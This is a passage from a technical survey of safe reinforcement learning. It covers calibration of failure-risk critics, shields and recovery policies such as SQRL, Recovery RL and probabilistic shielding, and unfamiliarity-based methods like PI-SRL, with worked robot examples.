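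The basic check is to collect the cases where the critic predicted about 5% and count how many ended in failure. If 1,000 such cases led to 50 failures, the critic is calibrated at that level, whereas 200 failures would mean it understates the risk fourfold. The cases should come from separate episodes, because predictions within one episode share the same outcome. Under the earlier rule that 25 failures give a relative error of 20%, checking a prediction of 5% takes about 500 episodes, and a prediction of 1 in 10,000 takes about 250,000.

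Two common measures summarise this check over all predictions. Expected calibration error groups predictions with similar values, finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed failure rate in each group, and averages the gaps. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Unlike calibration alone, it also reflects how well the critic separates dangerous cases from safe ones. A critic that always outputs the overall failure rate is perfectly calibrated but can't separate them at all. Neither measure suits rare failures, because a critic that always outputs zero still scores almost perfectly.

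The methods in this section distort the risk scale in several ways. Conservative safety critics are designed to overestimate risk. With α = 0.5, the value Bharadhwaj and colleagues used, this would add 50 percentage points to the estimated risk of the new valve setting in the earlier example. Separate buffers also inflate the estimates, though less obviously. Suppose 1% of the states an agent visits are danger states, and one state has a true risk of 5%. A classifier trained on equal numbers of safe and danger states will learn a risk of about 84% for that state. With 80% danger states, as in Ju and colleagues' batches, it will learn about 95%, ignoring the lower weight they give to early labels. They expect the unsafe buffer to help keep the critic calibrated. It may well keep the scale from drifting during training, but the estimates will still be too high. A designer who knows the natural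 share of danger states can convert the outputs back to the correct scale.

Designers often avoid the problem by tuning the threshold. *SEVI* (2026), a method for learning on real robots, sets its risk threshold for each task from 50 successful and 50 failed runs, which gave values of 0.44, 0.61 and 0.65. A designer would not knowingly accept a 65% chance of failure, so these values are cut-offs on a score rather than risk thresholds in the sense of ω. They seem fairly robust, since moving the risk threshold and a second threshold for uncertainty by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9% on every task.

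The training method can also improve calibration. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) prove that the value function, which TD learning estimates, is the predictor with the lowest Brier score at every moment of a task. They tested this on robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They trained the same network to predict success in two ways, once by TD and once as a classifier of final outcomes. On tasks not seen in training, the TD version had a lower Brier score in five of six comparisons. With a simpler network, the advantage was mostly small.

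For a real robot arm, TD lowered the Brier score from the classifier's 0.288 to 0.215. Half of the runs in that dataset were failures, so a constant prediction of 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the classifier and only somewhat worse than TD. A lower Brier score didn't always mean a better ranking. On another real robot, one of the older classifiers separated failures from successes best. All of these tasks had plenty of failures, many of them harmless, so the results provide little evidence about predicted risks of 1% or less.

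A designer can also correct a network after it is trained. Temperature scaling stretches or compresses the network's outputs to fit a separate set of outcomes, without changing their ranking. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) combines it with a group of networks and with conformal prediction, which uses held-out runs to choose an alarm threshold that keeps a certain kind of error below a chosen rate. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues choose their threshold from successful runs, so the guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fits a single correction curve to a network's value estimates and proves error bounds for a finite amount of data. It deals with ordinary reward, but the same approach could apply to the failure probability, which is also a value.

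Any such correction holds only for conditions like those in the data used to make it. Mao and colleagues, who predict from camera images whether a small racing car will stay on its track, warn that the predictions lose their calibration when the surroundings change. Small errors also build up over long forecasts. Mao and colleagues adapt the predictor to new images without needing new labels, which greatly reduced false positives.

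The agent's own learning changes the conditions too, so the check has to start again after every policy update. Acting on the estimates also limits the evidence available for checking them. If the agent avoids every action with a predicted risk above 20%, nobody finds out how many of those actions would have ended in failure. A critic that greatly overestimates their risk will keep doing so unless the agent sometimes takes one.

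## Using the estimate to keep a learning agent safe

A failure estimate protects an agent only if it changes what the agent does. The agent can reject any action whose predicted risk exceeds a limit, or hand control to a separate recovery policy when its own choice looks too risky. Researchers call a mechanism that blocks or replaces actions a shield. The designer can also include the risk in the learning objective, so that the agent gradually learns to prefer safer actions.

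### One decision with five actions

Suppose a walking robot chooses among five actions, one of which is a long stride, and the limit on predicted risk is 5%. So far its policy has been trained only on reward, so the robot takes the long stride half the time.

| Action | Probability under the policy | Expected return | Predicted risk | Predicted risk after a stumble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stride | 50% | 10 | 12% | 40% |
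| Normal stride | 20% | 8 | 4% | 30% |
| Short stride | 10% | 6 | 2% | 22% |
| Sidestep | 15% | 5 | 7% | 15% |
| Stand still | 5% | 1 | 1% | 35% |

Without protection, the average risk of the robot's choice is 8.1%. A filter removes the long stride and the sidestep and rescales the probabilities of the other three actions to 57%, 29% and 14%, which lowers the average risk to 3.0%.

With a recovery policy, the robot first draws an action from its original policy. It carries out a normal stride, but if it draws the long stride, the recovery policy replaces it with another action. The replacement need not be one of the five actions. For example, the robot might lower its body and widen its stance.

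Changing the objective affects which actions the robot learns to prefer, but doesn't block any of them. If the designer subtracts 10 times the risk from the return, the long stride scores 8.8 and the normal stride 7.6, so the robot still learns to prefer the long stride. At 50 times the risk, the long stride scores 4 and the normal stride 6, so it learns to prefer the normal stride. The designer can treat the penalty weight as a Lagrange multiplier and adjust it during learning, but until it reaches a suitable value, the robot may take any action.

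After a stumble, every action exceeds the risk limit, so the filter can't enforce it and needs a fallback rule. The usual rule is to take the action with the lowest predicted risk, here the sidestep at 15%, three times the 5% limit. If the estimates are noisy, the lowest of the five is also likely to be an underestimate. A recovery policy may produce a better action, but it can't help if the fall is already unavoidable.

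### Learning to fall before the real task

SQRL, which Srinivasan and colleagues built around their safety critic in 2020, is an early deep-learning version of the filter. In the first of two training phases, the agent learns an easier task where failures do little harm, such as in simulation or on a slow-moving robot. It looks for actions whose predicted risk is just below the limit, because their outcomes are the most useful for training the critic to locate the boundary.

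In the second phase, the agent learns the real task with the filter on. At each step it samples several actions from its policy, discards those whose predicted risk is above the limit, and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk. Training also uses a Lagrange multiplier so that the policy learns to propose fewer actions that the filter would reject.

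SQRL was tested on three simulated tasks. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer route around them. A four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to speed up to 0.4. A robot hand learned to rotate a cube by a quarter turn and then had to turn it further without dropping it.

During the second phase, the navigating agent fell into the lava about 1% of the time. The four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time, and about three times as often with the same learning algorithm but no critic. The hand dropped the cube less often than with any other method.

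These figures leave out the first phase, in which the four-legged robot took 500,000 steps, as many as in the second. Both phases took place in simulation, and the second changed only the task or, in one variant, the friction under the robot's feet. Leaving out the first phase would be reasonable if only the later falls could damage a real robot. The experiments show that a critic can carry over to a slightly harder task, which is easier than carrying over to a real robot.

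### Four assumptions behind the guarantee

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the filtered policy's discounted failure probability stays below the limit throughout the second phase. The proof needs four assumptions, which they do not make in the experiments.

The first is that the critic is exact for every state and action the agent experiences. No network trained on a limited number of failures is that accurate. Even a critic that was exact in the first phase would only give the risk of taking an action and then behaving as the agent did in that phase. If the robot later walks faster, the same step can have different consequences.

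The second assumption is that an action either can't lead directly to a failure state or does so with a probability above the limit. With a limit of 10%, this excludes any action with a 3% chance of an immediate fall, although such actions are common on real machines. The proof relies heavily on this assumption. If it held and the critic were exact, the filter could block every action that might lead directly to failure, and the agent would never fail as long as it had an acceptable action.

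Even then, the discount factor can let through actions that are riskier than the limit. It was 0.7 in the experiments with the four-legged robot, so an action with a 12% chance of an immediate fall scores 8.4% and is allowed under a 10% limit. To prevent this, the assumption would have to exclude all probabilities between 0 and about 14%.

Third, the first-phase data must cover all the states and actions that occur in the second phase. No finite dataset can do this exactly when states and actions are continuous. The condition may roughly hold for a robot that walks a little faster, but this is less plausible for a robot hand that turns a cube further than it has practised.

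The last assumption is that in every non-failure state, some action has a non-zero chance of leading to another non-failure state. This is true of almost any robot, but it is too weak for the proof, which requires an action whose total risk is below the limit. A robot that has tipped too far to recover may have no such action, even though it can still move to another state in which it hasn't yet hit the ground.

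### A separate recovery policy

SQRL trains one policy both to earn reward and to avoid failure, and these aims can conflict. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) gives each aim its own policy. The task policy learns only from the reward, while the recovery policy learns only to reduce the critic's risk estimate. The recovery policy takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above the limit.

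The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded violations, so the agent starts with some information about what leads to failure. In one task, a simulated arm has to pull a red block out from among other blocks without toppling any. To collect the records, the designers steered the gripper towards the red block and added random movements once it was close. This produced 20,000 recorded moves, of which 363 involved a violation. The agent did about as well with 1,000 recorded moves, which at the same rate would include about 18 violations. Somebody still has to cause these failures, but they can do it under supervision and choose failures that cause little damage.

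Replacing actions can interfere with learning. Suppose the task policy proposes a lunge at the block and the recovery policy pulls the arm back. If the agent stores the move under the action it carried out, the task policy never learns that proposing a lunge brings no progress, and it may keep proposing lunges. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the move under the proposed action. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

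They tested the method on six simulated tasks, three of them simple navigation problems, and on a da Vinci surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching nearby obstacles. They measured efficiency as the number of successes plus 1, divided by the number of violations plus 1. The method was 2 to 20 times as efficient as the next best one in simulation and 3 times as efficient on the robot. The comparison included SQRL only in the simulations, and each method had only three training runs on the robot.

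The ratio can exaggerate differences between methods that rarely fail. An agent with 99 successes scores 50 if it has one violation and 20 if it has four. Users also can't tell from the ratio whether the failure probability is below ω. Still, in most tasks the new method had few violations and a high success rate, so its advantage doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

The remaining violations had different causes in the two tasks. When the arm toppled a block, the recovery policy was already in control at least 95% of the time. In those cases, the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the failure, perhaps because the critic detected it too late. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations, so a better recovery policy alone would not have prevented them. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human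 supervisor when recovery is difficult to learn. This could help with the blocks if the critic detects the danger early enough, but not when the critic fails to detect it.

### Judging a whole manoeuvre

A filter that examines one short action at a time may react too late. A car can accelerate safely towards a green light and then be unable to stop when the light turns red. Probabilistic Option Shielding, the method of Ascari and colleagues, therefore judges each manoeuvre as a whole, for example the drive to the next intersection. (An "option" is an action that lasts several steps.)

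The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each manoeuvre by the estimated probability that the manoeuvre is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes risky manoeuvres less likely instead of rejecting them outright. If the walking robot did this with its five actions, the average risk would fall only from 8.1% to 7.9%, because a 12% risk lowers an action's weight by only 12%. Reweighting works much better when dangerous choices are almost certain to fail. In the simulated city, the safety rules were reliable, so the weight of a manoeuvre that would run into pedestrians was close to zero.

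The agent had to cross the city to a fixed goal. In half the episodes, chosen at random, it was school time and pedestrians blocked the shortest route. The larger of two maps also had a military zone that was always forbidden. On the smaller map, the agent had to repeat its previous move with probability 0.3, so it couldn't always brake or turn in time.

With a critic trained beforehand, the agent committed almost no violations on the large map. When the critic learned alongside the policy, the agent committed 87% fewer violations than one that chose manoeuvres without protection and 83% fewer than one that used a Lagrange multiplier, the only other agents that consistently reached the goal. On the small map, the pre-trained critic reduced violations by 99% relative to the multiplier method, and the critic that learned alongside the policy reduced them by 80%. A shield that looked only one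 step ahead had four times as many violations on that map as the agent whose critic learned alongside the policy.

An 83% reduction can leave many failures. The multiplier method produced about 770 violations on the large map in its tuning runs, and 83% fewer would still be about 130. The manoeuvres also helped the agent to reach the goal, since agents that had them could learn the large map even without a shield. Ascari and colleagues supplied the manoeuvres by hand and have not yet tested the method in a more realistic driving simulator.

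A manoeuvre's estimated safety doesn't depend on which manoeuvres the agent chooses later, so the critic can learn from old data and doesn't go out of date when the agent changes its route. But the estimate also excludes any danger that comes after the manoeuvre. The critic rates a manoeuvre as safe if it ends safely at an intersection, even if every exit from there is dangerous.

### Practising in a learned model

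*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, by Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), moves most of the dangerous practice into a model that the agent learns from its own data. Seven neural networks predict the next state, and the method uses the model only where their predictions are similar enough. The safety filter learns entirely from simulated runs in this model. It receives a reward of 1 for every step that is safe and where the predictions are similar enough. If either condition fails, the run ends with a large penalty.

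For each state, the filter sets a boundary between allowed and disallowed actions. If the agent proposes a disallowed action, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed one. The agent then learns its task in the real environment with the filter on, and the new data improve the model. This expands the trusted region, so the next filter can allow more actions.

Eisele and colleagues prove a lower bound on the expected time to failure. Let T be the number of steps before the system fails or leaves the trusted region, and let γ be the filter's discount factor. The value that the filter learns, Q, satisfies

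E(γᵀ) = (1 − (1 − γ)Q)/2.

The left side is the discounted failure probability. Because γᵀ curves upwards as a function of T, its average is at least γ raised to the average of T. Taking logarithms gives

E(T) ≥ log E(γᵀ) / log γ.

With γ = 0.99 and Q = 90, the discounted failure probability is 5% and the expected time to failure is at least 298 steps. It may be much longer. If the chance of failure is the same at every step, the expected time is about 1,900 steps.

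A long average time to failure doesn't rule out early failures. A robot that falls immediately in 5% of runs and never falls in the others has an infinite expected time to failure. The bound applies to the exact value of Q, but in practice a network estimates Q from runs in the learned model.

The tests used two simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In one, a cart had to carry a balanced pole to a goal near the end of its track, and the method failed at most once in each training run. The other was a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. In both tasks, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three comparison methods. It earned as much reward as the better of the two safe-learning methods on the walker, and more than both on the cart. A similar model-based agent without a filter earned more reward in both tasks.

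The method needs a lot of initial data, however. The cart required 30,000 recorded moves and the walker 4 million, although each later round of learning added only 40,000. Eisele and colleagues collected the initial data without safety constraints and didn't count any failures during that period. They gave two of the comparison methods a warm-up of the same length, also without counting failures. The result is therefore most useful for an operator who already has extensive records or can gather them safely.

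### Small risks that add up

Limiting the risk of each action does not necessarily limit the risk of a whole episode. Suppose a robot takes 500 actions in an episode, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a fall, and after any action that doesn't cause one, a recovery policy could keep the robot safe for the rest of the episode. A filter that rejects actions with a risk above 1% accepts all 500, so the recovery policy never takes over. The probability of a fall during the episode is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

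The problem would disappear if the critic gave the exact, undiscounted risk of the policy the agent actually follows, because its estimate for the first action would then include the risk of all later ones. Critics that assume safer behaviour afterwards, or that discount later failures, do not fully count this later risk.

SQRL's settings for the four-legged robot show how far the discounted estimate can fall below the true risk. With a discount factor of 0.7 and a limit of 10%, an action that makes a fall certain seven steps later scores only 8.2% and passes. A robot with a 4.7% chance of falling at every step also passes, although it would last only about 21 steps on average in a 500-step episode. The actual robot did far better. The limit seems to have been useful for flagging dangerous moments, but it doesn't measure the risk of a fall over a whole episode.

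One approach is to divide the episode's risk limit among its steps. *RECREG* (2026) accepts the task policy's action only if the risk of taking it and then following a backup policy is below that step's share. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the episode's limit then holds, provided that the risk checks are correct and the backup policy meets the limit from the start. For example, with a perfectly safe backup policy, a 5% limit and 500 steps, each action may add at most 0.01% to the risk, so together they can add at most 5%.

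Measuring a share as small as 0.01% to within 10% takes about a million ordinary episodes. If the transition probabilities are known, Goodall and Belardinelli's method can enforce the limit from the first step of training. Otherwise the agent has to learn the probabilities or the critic first. Equal shares can also be wasteful, since a robot that stands still for 400 steps can't use those steps' shares for a difficult crossing later.

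A more flexible approach is to let the agent carry a risk allowance. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a method in which the agent assigns a new allowance to each possible next state. The average of the new allowances, weighted by each state's probability, can't exceed the current one, and no state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from there.

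Suppose a robot has a risk allowance of 5%, and a path leads to a dry floor with probability 0.9 and to an icy ramp with probability 0.1. The lowest achievable risk is zero on the floor and 20% on the ramp. The path's risk is therefore at least 0.1 × 20% = 2%, so the robot may take it. It can then assign an allowance of 20% to the ramp and about 3.3% to the floor, because 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3.3% is about 5%. If the robot's allowance were only 1%, the shield would block the path.

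This limits the undiscounted risk of every episode to 5%, even before the agent has learned anything about reward. It also keeps the best safe policy, or one very close to it, available to the agent. However, the designer must know the transition probabilities that matter for safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues warn that an earlier probabilistic shield, which also relied on a model, could exceed its safety limit in practice.

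Several newer methods try to do without this knowledge. *ProSh* (2025) also gives the agent a risk budget but uses a learned critic to estimate what a backup policy could achieve, so its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the transition probabilities during learning and recomputes the shield from them. This requires deciding how often to recompute the shield and how much exploration to allow while the estimates are still poor.

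*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that tracks the safety cost accumulated so far in an episode. It can permit riskier actions early on and becomes stricter as the cost builds up. For failures that end the episode, the shield would have to track predicted risks instead, because the actual cost stays at zero until the failure happens.

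### When the filter is too strict

A filter that permits only standing still may prevent every fall, but the robot will never learn to walk. Smaller overestimates of risk can also reduce the return. If the critic overestimates each risk in the five-action example by two percentage points, the normal stride has an estimated risk of 6%, so the filter rejects it, and the best remaining action has a return of 6 instead of 8. If the critic overestimates by five points, no action passes, and the fallback rule makes the robot stand still, for a return of 1.

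The experiments show the same trade-off. With SQRL, the robot hand dropped fewer cubes but performed worse than the agent without a critic, which Srinivasan and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. When no action passed the safety check, the fallback usually steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn for the rest of the episode. In the navigation task, a limit of 5% made the agent take the long way round the lava, while a limit of 20% let it cross the bridge. A user can therefore adjust the agent's caution by changing the limit, even if the limit doesn't match the true failure probability.

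An overly strict filter also restricts what the agent can discover. Early in training, the SQRL critic predicted failure for most actions and would have rejected many safe ones. Srinivasan and colleagues reduced this problem by computing the critic's targets as if the policy's next action were unfiltered. Eisele and colleagues instead penalised their filter for blocking more actions than necessary. When they removed this penalty, the cart still rarely failed, but it earned less reward.

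*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) points out that an agent whose shield rejects actions may still fail to find the best policy, even with perfect safety information. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the policy the agent learns and the shielded policy it acts on. Ascari and colleagues' reweighting comes from this paper and makes the shield part of the policy, so the agent accounts for the shield's effect as it learns.

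A shield can also speed up learning, because the agent wastes less time on episodes that end early. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) found that agents in Pac-Man and a service-robot task needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes when they had a shield. The shield computed the risks from a model of the dangerous parts of the task, so the agent didn't have to learn them from failures. SQRL also made learning faster and steadier on the four-legged robot, where an unprotected agent kept losing reward when it tried new behaviour and fell.

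## Judging danger by unfamiliarity instead of by past failures

Most of these safeguards depend on a risk estimate learned from failures. García and Fernández objected to this in 2012 and proposed an algorithm that doesn't need the estimate, Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning (PI-SRL). PI-SRL treats a state as risky if it is unlike every state the agent remembers. In such states, a safe but mediocre baseline controller takes over.

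### A memory of safe behaviour

PI-SRL stores a set of cases, each recording a state, the action to take there and the state's value. To judge a new state, the agent measures the straight-line distance to the nearest stored state. If the distance is at most θ, the new state counts as familiar and its risk is 0; otherwise its risk is 1.

In the first stage, the agent copies the baseline controller. The memory starts empty, so at first every state is unfamiliar and the controller chooses every action. The agent stores these actions and repeats them whenever it comes within θ of a stored state. In three of the four test tasks, the agent hardly needed the controller after 25 to 50 episodes.

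García and Fernández stored 600,000 cases from 100 helicopter flights, but a copy of the baseline controller built from these recordings alone kept crashing. Small differences between the copy's actions and the controller's added up until the helicopter was far from any recorded state. PI-SRL returns control to the baseline controller at that point, so it collects new cases in the unrecorded states that the copy reaches.

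In the second stage, the agent adds random noise with standard deviation σ to its remembered actions. If the noise leads to an unfamiliar state, the baseline controller acts until the agent reaches a familiar one. The agent updates its memory only after episodes that score nearly as well as the best so far. It then adds the unfamiliar states it visited, and replaces a remembered action with the noisy one if the TD error was positive, meaning the result was better than expected. Failed episodes usually score too low to trigger an update, so PI-SRL learns almost nothing about where the failures are.

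The method has four settings. θ is the average distance between successive states under the baseline controller. An episode counts as good if its score is within Θ of the best, where Θ is 5% of the best score. The memory holds at most η cases, with η depending on how much the controller's runs vary. When the memory is full, the agent drops the least-used cases. The user finds σ by trial, starting very low and raising it until the policy is good or the damage becomes too great.

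| Task | State variables | θ | Maximum cases, η | σ with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | 3 | 0.01 | 207 | 0.09 |
| Pole balancing | 4 | 0.02 | 12,572 | 0.00009 |
| Helicopter hovering | 12 | 0.3 | 49,735 | 0.009 |
| Business simulator | 12 | 100 | 513 | 90 |

The best σ varies by a factor of a million between tasks, so a value that works in one task is a poor guide to the best value in another. Searching for the best σ can itself cause failures.

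### The comparison with a failure-probability learner

García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with Geibel and Wysotzki's method, which weights value against risk, and with an evolutionary method that won a 2009 helicopter-control competition. They averaged the results over ten runs.

In the parking task, a car has to get round an obstacle and into a garage. With σ = 0.0009, PI-SRL had no collisions but earned only slightly more than the baseline. With σ = 0.09, it earned about 6.1 per trial, compared with the baseline's 4.75, but it averaged 78.8 collisions in 500 trials, or nearly one in six, which is poor for a method meant to explore safely. The failure-probability learner did no better, because it kept driving into the wall when its weighting favoured reward.

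PI-SRL had its best result in helicopter hovering. With σ = 0.0009, it had no crashes in 5,000 flights, and its average penalty was about 36,000 per flight, compared with 78,000 for the baseline. Halving the penalty without a crash seems a considerable success, although García and Fernández call this performance weak because a higher σ lowered the penalty to about 15,000, with some crashes. The evolutionary method's penalty was slightly lower than that, but it had many more crashes.

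The failure-probability learner learned its risk function only around episode 3,000 in the helicopter task and around episode 6,000 of 12,000 in pole balancing. After that, it failed much less often when its weighting favoured safety, though in pole balancing it also earned little reward. It never learned the risk in the business simulator, where PI-SRL had no bankruptcies at its lower settings.

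The number of failures also depended on where the rewards were. In pole balancing, the highest rewards were for an upright pole and a centred cart, so PI-SRL moved away from failure as it learned. At the highest-reward setting, 52% of its failures came in the first third of training. In the parking task, shorter routes passed closer to the obstacle, so improving the policy made collisions more likely.

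The comparison favours PI-SRL in some respects. Geibel and Wysotzki tested their method with a limited set of actions, so García and Fernández had to adapt it to continuous actions. They stored value and risk in a memory of cases and added random noise to the actions. They also tried three fixed weights per task instead of searching for the best weight under a risk threshold ω. A different adaptation might have learned faster.

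Both methods started from the same safe behaviour, but only PI-SRL could return to the baseline controller when it judged a state dangerous. A safe start may even slow a method that learns failure probabilities, since it has fewer failures to learn from. A fairer test would let both methods use the baseline controller as a fallback, as Recovery RL later did by pairing a safety critic with a fallback policy. PI-SRL can't run without a fallback, and García and Fernández's 2015 survey groups it with methods in which the learner asks a teacher for help.

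How well PI-SRL learns depends on the quality of that teacher. When García and Fernández started the helicopter from a policy that occasionally crashed, PI-SRL still learned to hover well but crashed more often while learning. When the initial policy crashed on almost every flight, PI-SRL improved it but never learned to hover well.

### Familiar dangers and harmless novelties

One of García and Fernández's own experiments shows that a familiar state can be dangerous. After the agent had learned to park safely, they tripled the random noise in the car's steering and set σ to zero, so the agent did not explore. The car then hit the wall repeatedly. PI-SRL still assigned every remembered state a risk of zero, although the same actions in those states had become dangerous.

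The parking task also includes unfamiliar states that are harmless. The baseline controller always drove round the upper side of the obstacle, so the shorter route below it was unfamiliar and had a risk of 1. By trial 200, the agent had found a safe path along the lower side and forgotten the old one. It found this path only because the noise took it into states that its risk function classed as dangerous.

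Unfamiliarity measures how little the agent knows about a state, so it gives only limited information about ρ, the probability of reaching a failure state from there. One safe episode shows with 95% confidence only that ρ is below 95%, and showing that ρ is below 1% takes about 300 safe episodes. PI-SRL treats a state as safe after a single visit, so it has to rely on the assumption that the baseline controller is safe.

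If risk changes smoothly, a state's distance from a remembered state limits its probability of failure. Suppose the remembered state has a risk of 0.1%, and the risk rises by at most 2 percentage points per unit of distance. A state 2 units away has a risk of at most 4.1%. With a risk threshold of 5%, the agent could trust states up to 2.45 units away. But PI-SRL bases its distance cutoff, θ, on the length of the controller's steps, which is unrelated to a risk threshold. Near a cliff edge, where one step can raise the risk from almost 0 to 1, a safe θ would have to be tiny.

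Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, tested whether unfamiliarity can reveal failures that nobody has seen. Like Eisele and colleagues, they measured unfamiliarity by how much several neural networks disagreed about the next state. The networks learned from 1,000 runs of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden area. The resulting filter classified states as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe states and on unsafe ones) of 94%. However, the unfamiliar states in this test were nearly the same as the dangerous ones, because the danger began where the data ended. Seo and colleagues also warn that the networks' predictions can be wrong in familiar situations.

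### What else can stand in for failures

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues use the reward to identify danger. They call a move fatal if its reward is below a safety threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal move from there. A state is critical if such a policy exists but at least one action might lead to a fatal move or a supercritical state. All other states are safe.

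Their safety function estimates the lowest reward the agent will receive if it takes a given action and then hands over to a backup policy. The backup policy can be an existing controller, or the agent can learn one from a modified Bellman equation:

Q(x, u) = min over x′ of min[r, max over u′ of Q(x′, u′)].

Here Q is the lowest reward still to come, instead of the sum of all rewards. The agent explores outwards from its starting state, trying every action that the safety function accepts before moving on to more distant states.

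One test used a simplified gas turbine, where more fuel gives more power but can cause a damaging hum. At each step, the hum is multiplied by twice the fuel level, so it grows whenever the fuel is above 0.5, and the fuel can change by only 0.05 per step. With the fuel at 0.95 and the hum at 1, the reward is 3.6, three times the average under the best policy, but failure is already unavoidable. Even if the controller cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the next rewards are 3.1, 2.6, 1.7, 0.2 and −2.2, and any reward below −1 means failure.

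A binary failure signal would not warn the agent until the last of these steps. The lowest future reward falls gradually as the starting hum increases, so the agent can notice the trend while it can still escape. In two experiments, the agent explored large parts of the state space without a fatal move and gathered enough data to learn the best policy. However, the simulation had only two state variables and no randomness.

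The method also needs a reward that falls before a failure. In Geibel and Wysotzki's tank task, the reward depends only on the outflow, so a tank about to overflow can earn as much as a half-full one. A designer could instead use the distance between the tank level and its limits. The agent could then learn from near misses before its first failure, which TD learning of ρ cannot do when its estimates start at zero. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) reports that a measure of distance to terminal states was crucial for safety. Most of the remaining failures came from regions that the agent's safety policy had not practised enough beforehand.

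A designer who knows the transition probabilities can also calculate ρ directly, without data from past failures. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* presents another approach, a method from control theory called RLBUS. It keeps the agent within a set of states where backup policies can maintain safety, and guarantees no safety violations during training.

Partial knowledge also helps. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents began with more or less accurate beliefs about the effects of their actions.

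The best-informed agent entered unsafe states 14.4 times on average and crossed a dangerous bridge 407 times. An agent with no information and a strict risk limit crossed it fewer than 30 times, because it could not tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

Smoothness lets the agent apply what it learns in one state to similar states. In *A Learnable Safety Measure*, Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) used this smoothness to learn a safety measure with Gaussian processes, which predict a value from nearby observations and estimate the prediction's uncertainty. Their method greatly reduced failures during learning but could guarantee safety only after learning.

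### Why learning without failures needs prior knowledge

Suppose an agent controls a plant with two unmarked valves, one of which bursts the vessel when opened. The agent receives a signal of 1 after a burst and 0 otherwise, so it can't tell which valve is dangerous until it opens one. Any rule that opens the left valve first fails if that valve is dangerous, and the same goes for the right. Choosing at random fails half the time. Opening neither avoids a burst only if doing nothing is safe, which the agent would have to know beforehand, and the agent learns nothing about the valves.

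Without prior knowledge, an agent can't be sure of learning which actions are dangerous without failing at least once. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that, with only a binary signal and no earlier data, an agent using their safety critic has to fail a few times. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) reaches the same conclusion and therefore assumes a safe baseline policy. However, the number of failures need not be large. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) proves that an agent with a binary damage signal can identify all unsafe actions in a finite expected time.

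*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies how far an agent can rely on caution instead of learning from failures. The agent either follows an existing policy or abstains, which always earns zero. It knows that the policy works well in one familiar situation and that rewards change at a limited rate as situations get further from that one. Under these assumptions, an agent that at first acts only near familiar situations can learn where acting is worthwhile, and its average loss per decision, compared with the best choices, shrinks towards zero. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee this. The agent must either risk disaster or abstain forever, even if acting would have been harmless. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of variables grows.

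### Combining unfamiliarity with a failure estimate

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, which resembles PI-SRL but keeps a TD estimate of future cost. The agent learns a model of its environment and adds a penalty to the cost wherever the model is uncertain. A safe baseline policy takes over when the cost so far plus the discounted, pessimistic estimate of future cost reaches a budget. When the agent trains in the model, each run ends if the baseline would take over, so the agent learns to avoid triggering the baseline when it can earn more reward on its own.

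Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the budget in every learning episode. The proof assumes a safe baseline, a model with reliable error estimates and known limits on how quickly the environment's behaviour changes. The budget applies to discounted costs, so if the only cost is 1 for a failure, later failures count for less. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 5%, an action with an estimated failure risk of 50% would be allowed after 230 steps, because its discounted risk is just under 5%.

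Seo and colleagues simulated a robot arm pulling the middle block from a stack of three, and judged danger by both unfamiliarity and a score for known failures. They tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| Unfamiliarity only, learned from successful runs | 28% | 71% | 1% |
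| Both | 20% | 72% | 8% |

Each signal prevented some failures, and together they prevented more. But the combination hardly increased the success rate compared with unfamiliarity alone. It mostly turned failures into unfinished attempts, which is still an improvement if failures cause damage.

*SEVI* (2026) combines the two signals while a robot learns. Its safety critic outputs a risk estimate and a measure of how much evidence supports it. A recovery policy takes over if the estimated risk is too high or too little evidence supports the estimate. When the critic received more training data from one region, its uncertainty there fell, as it should.

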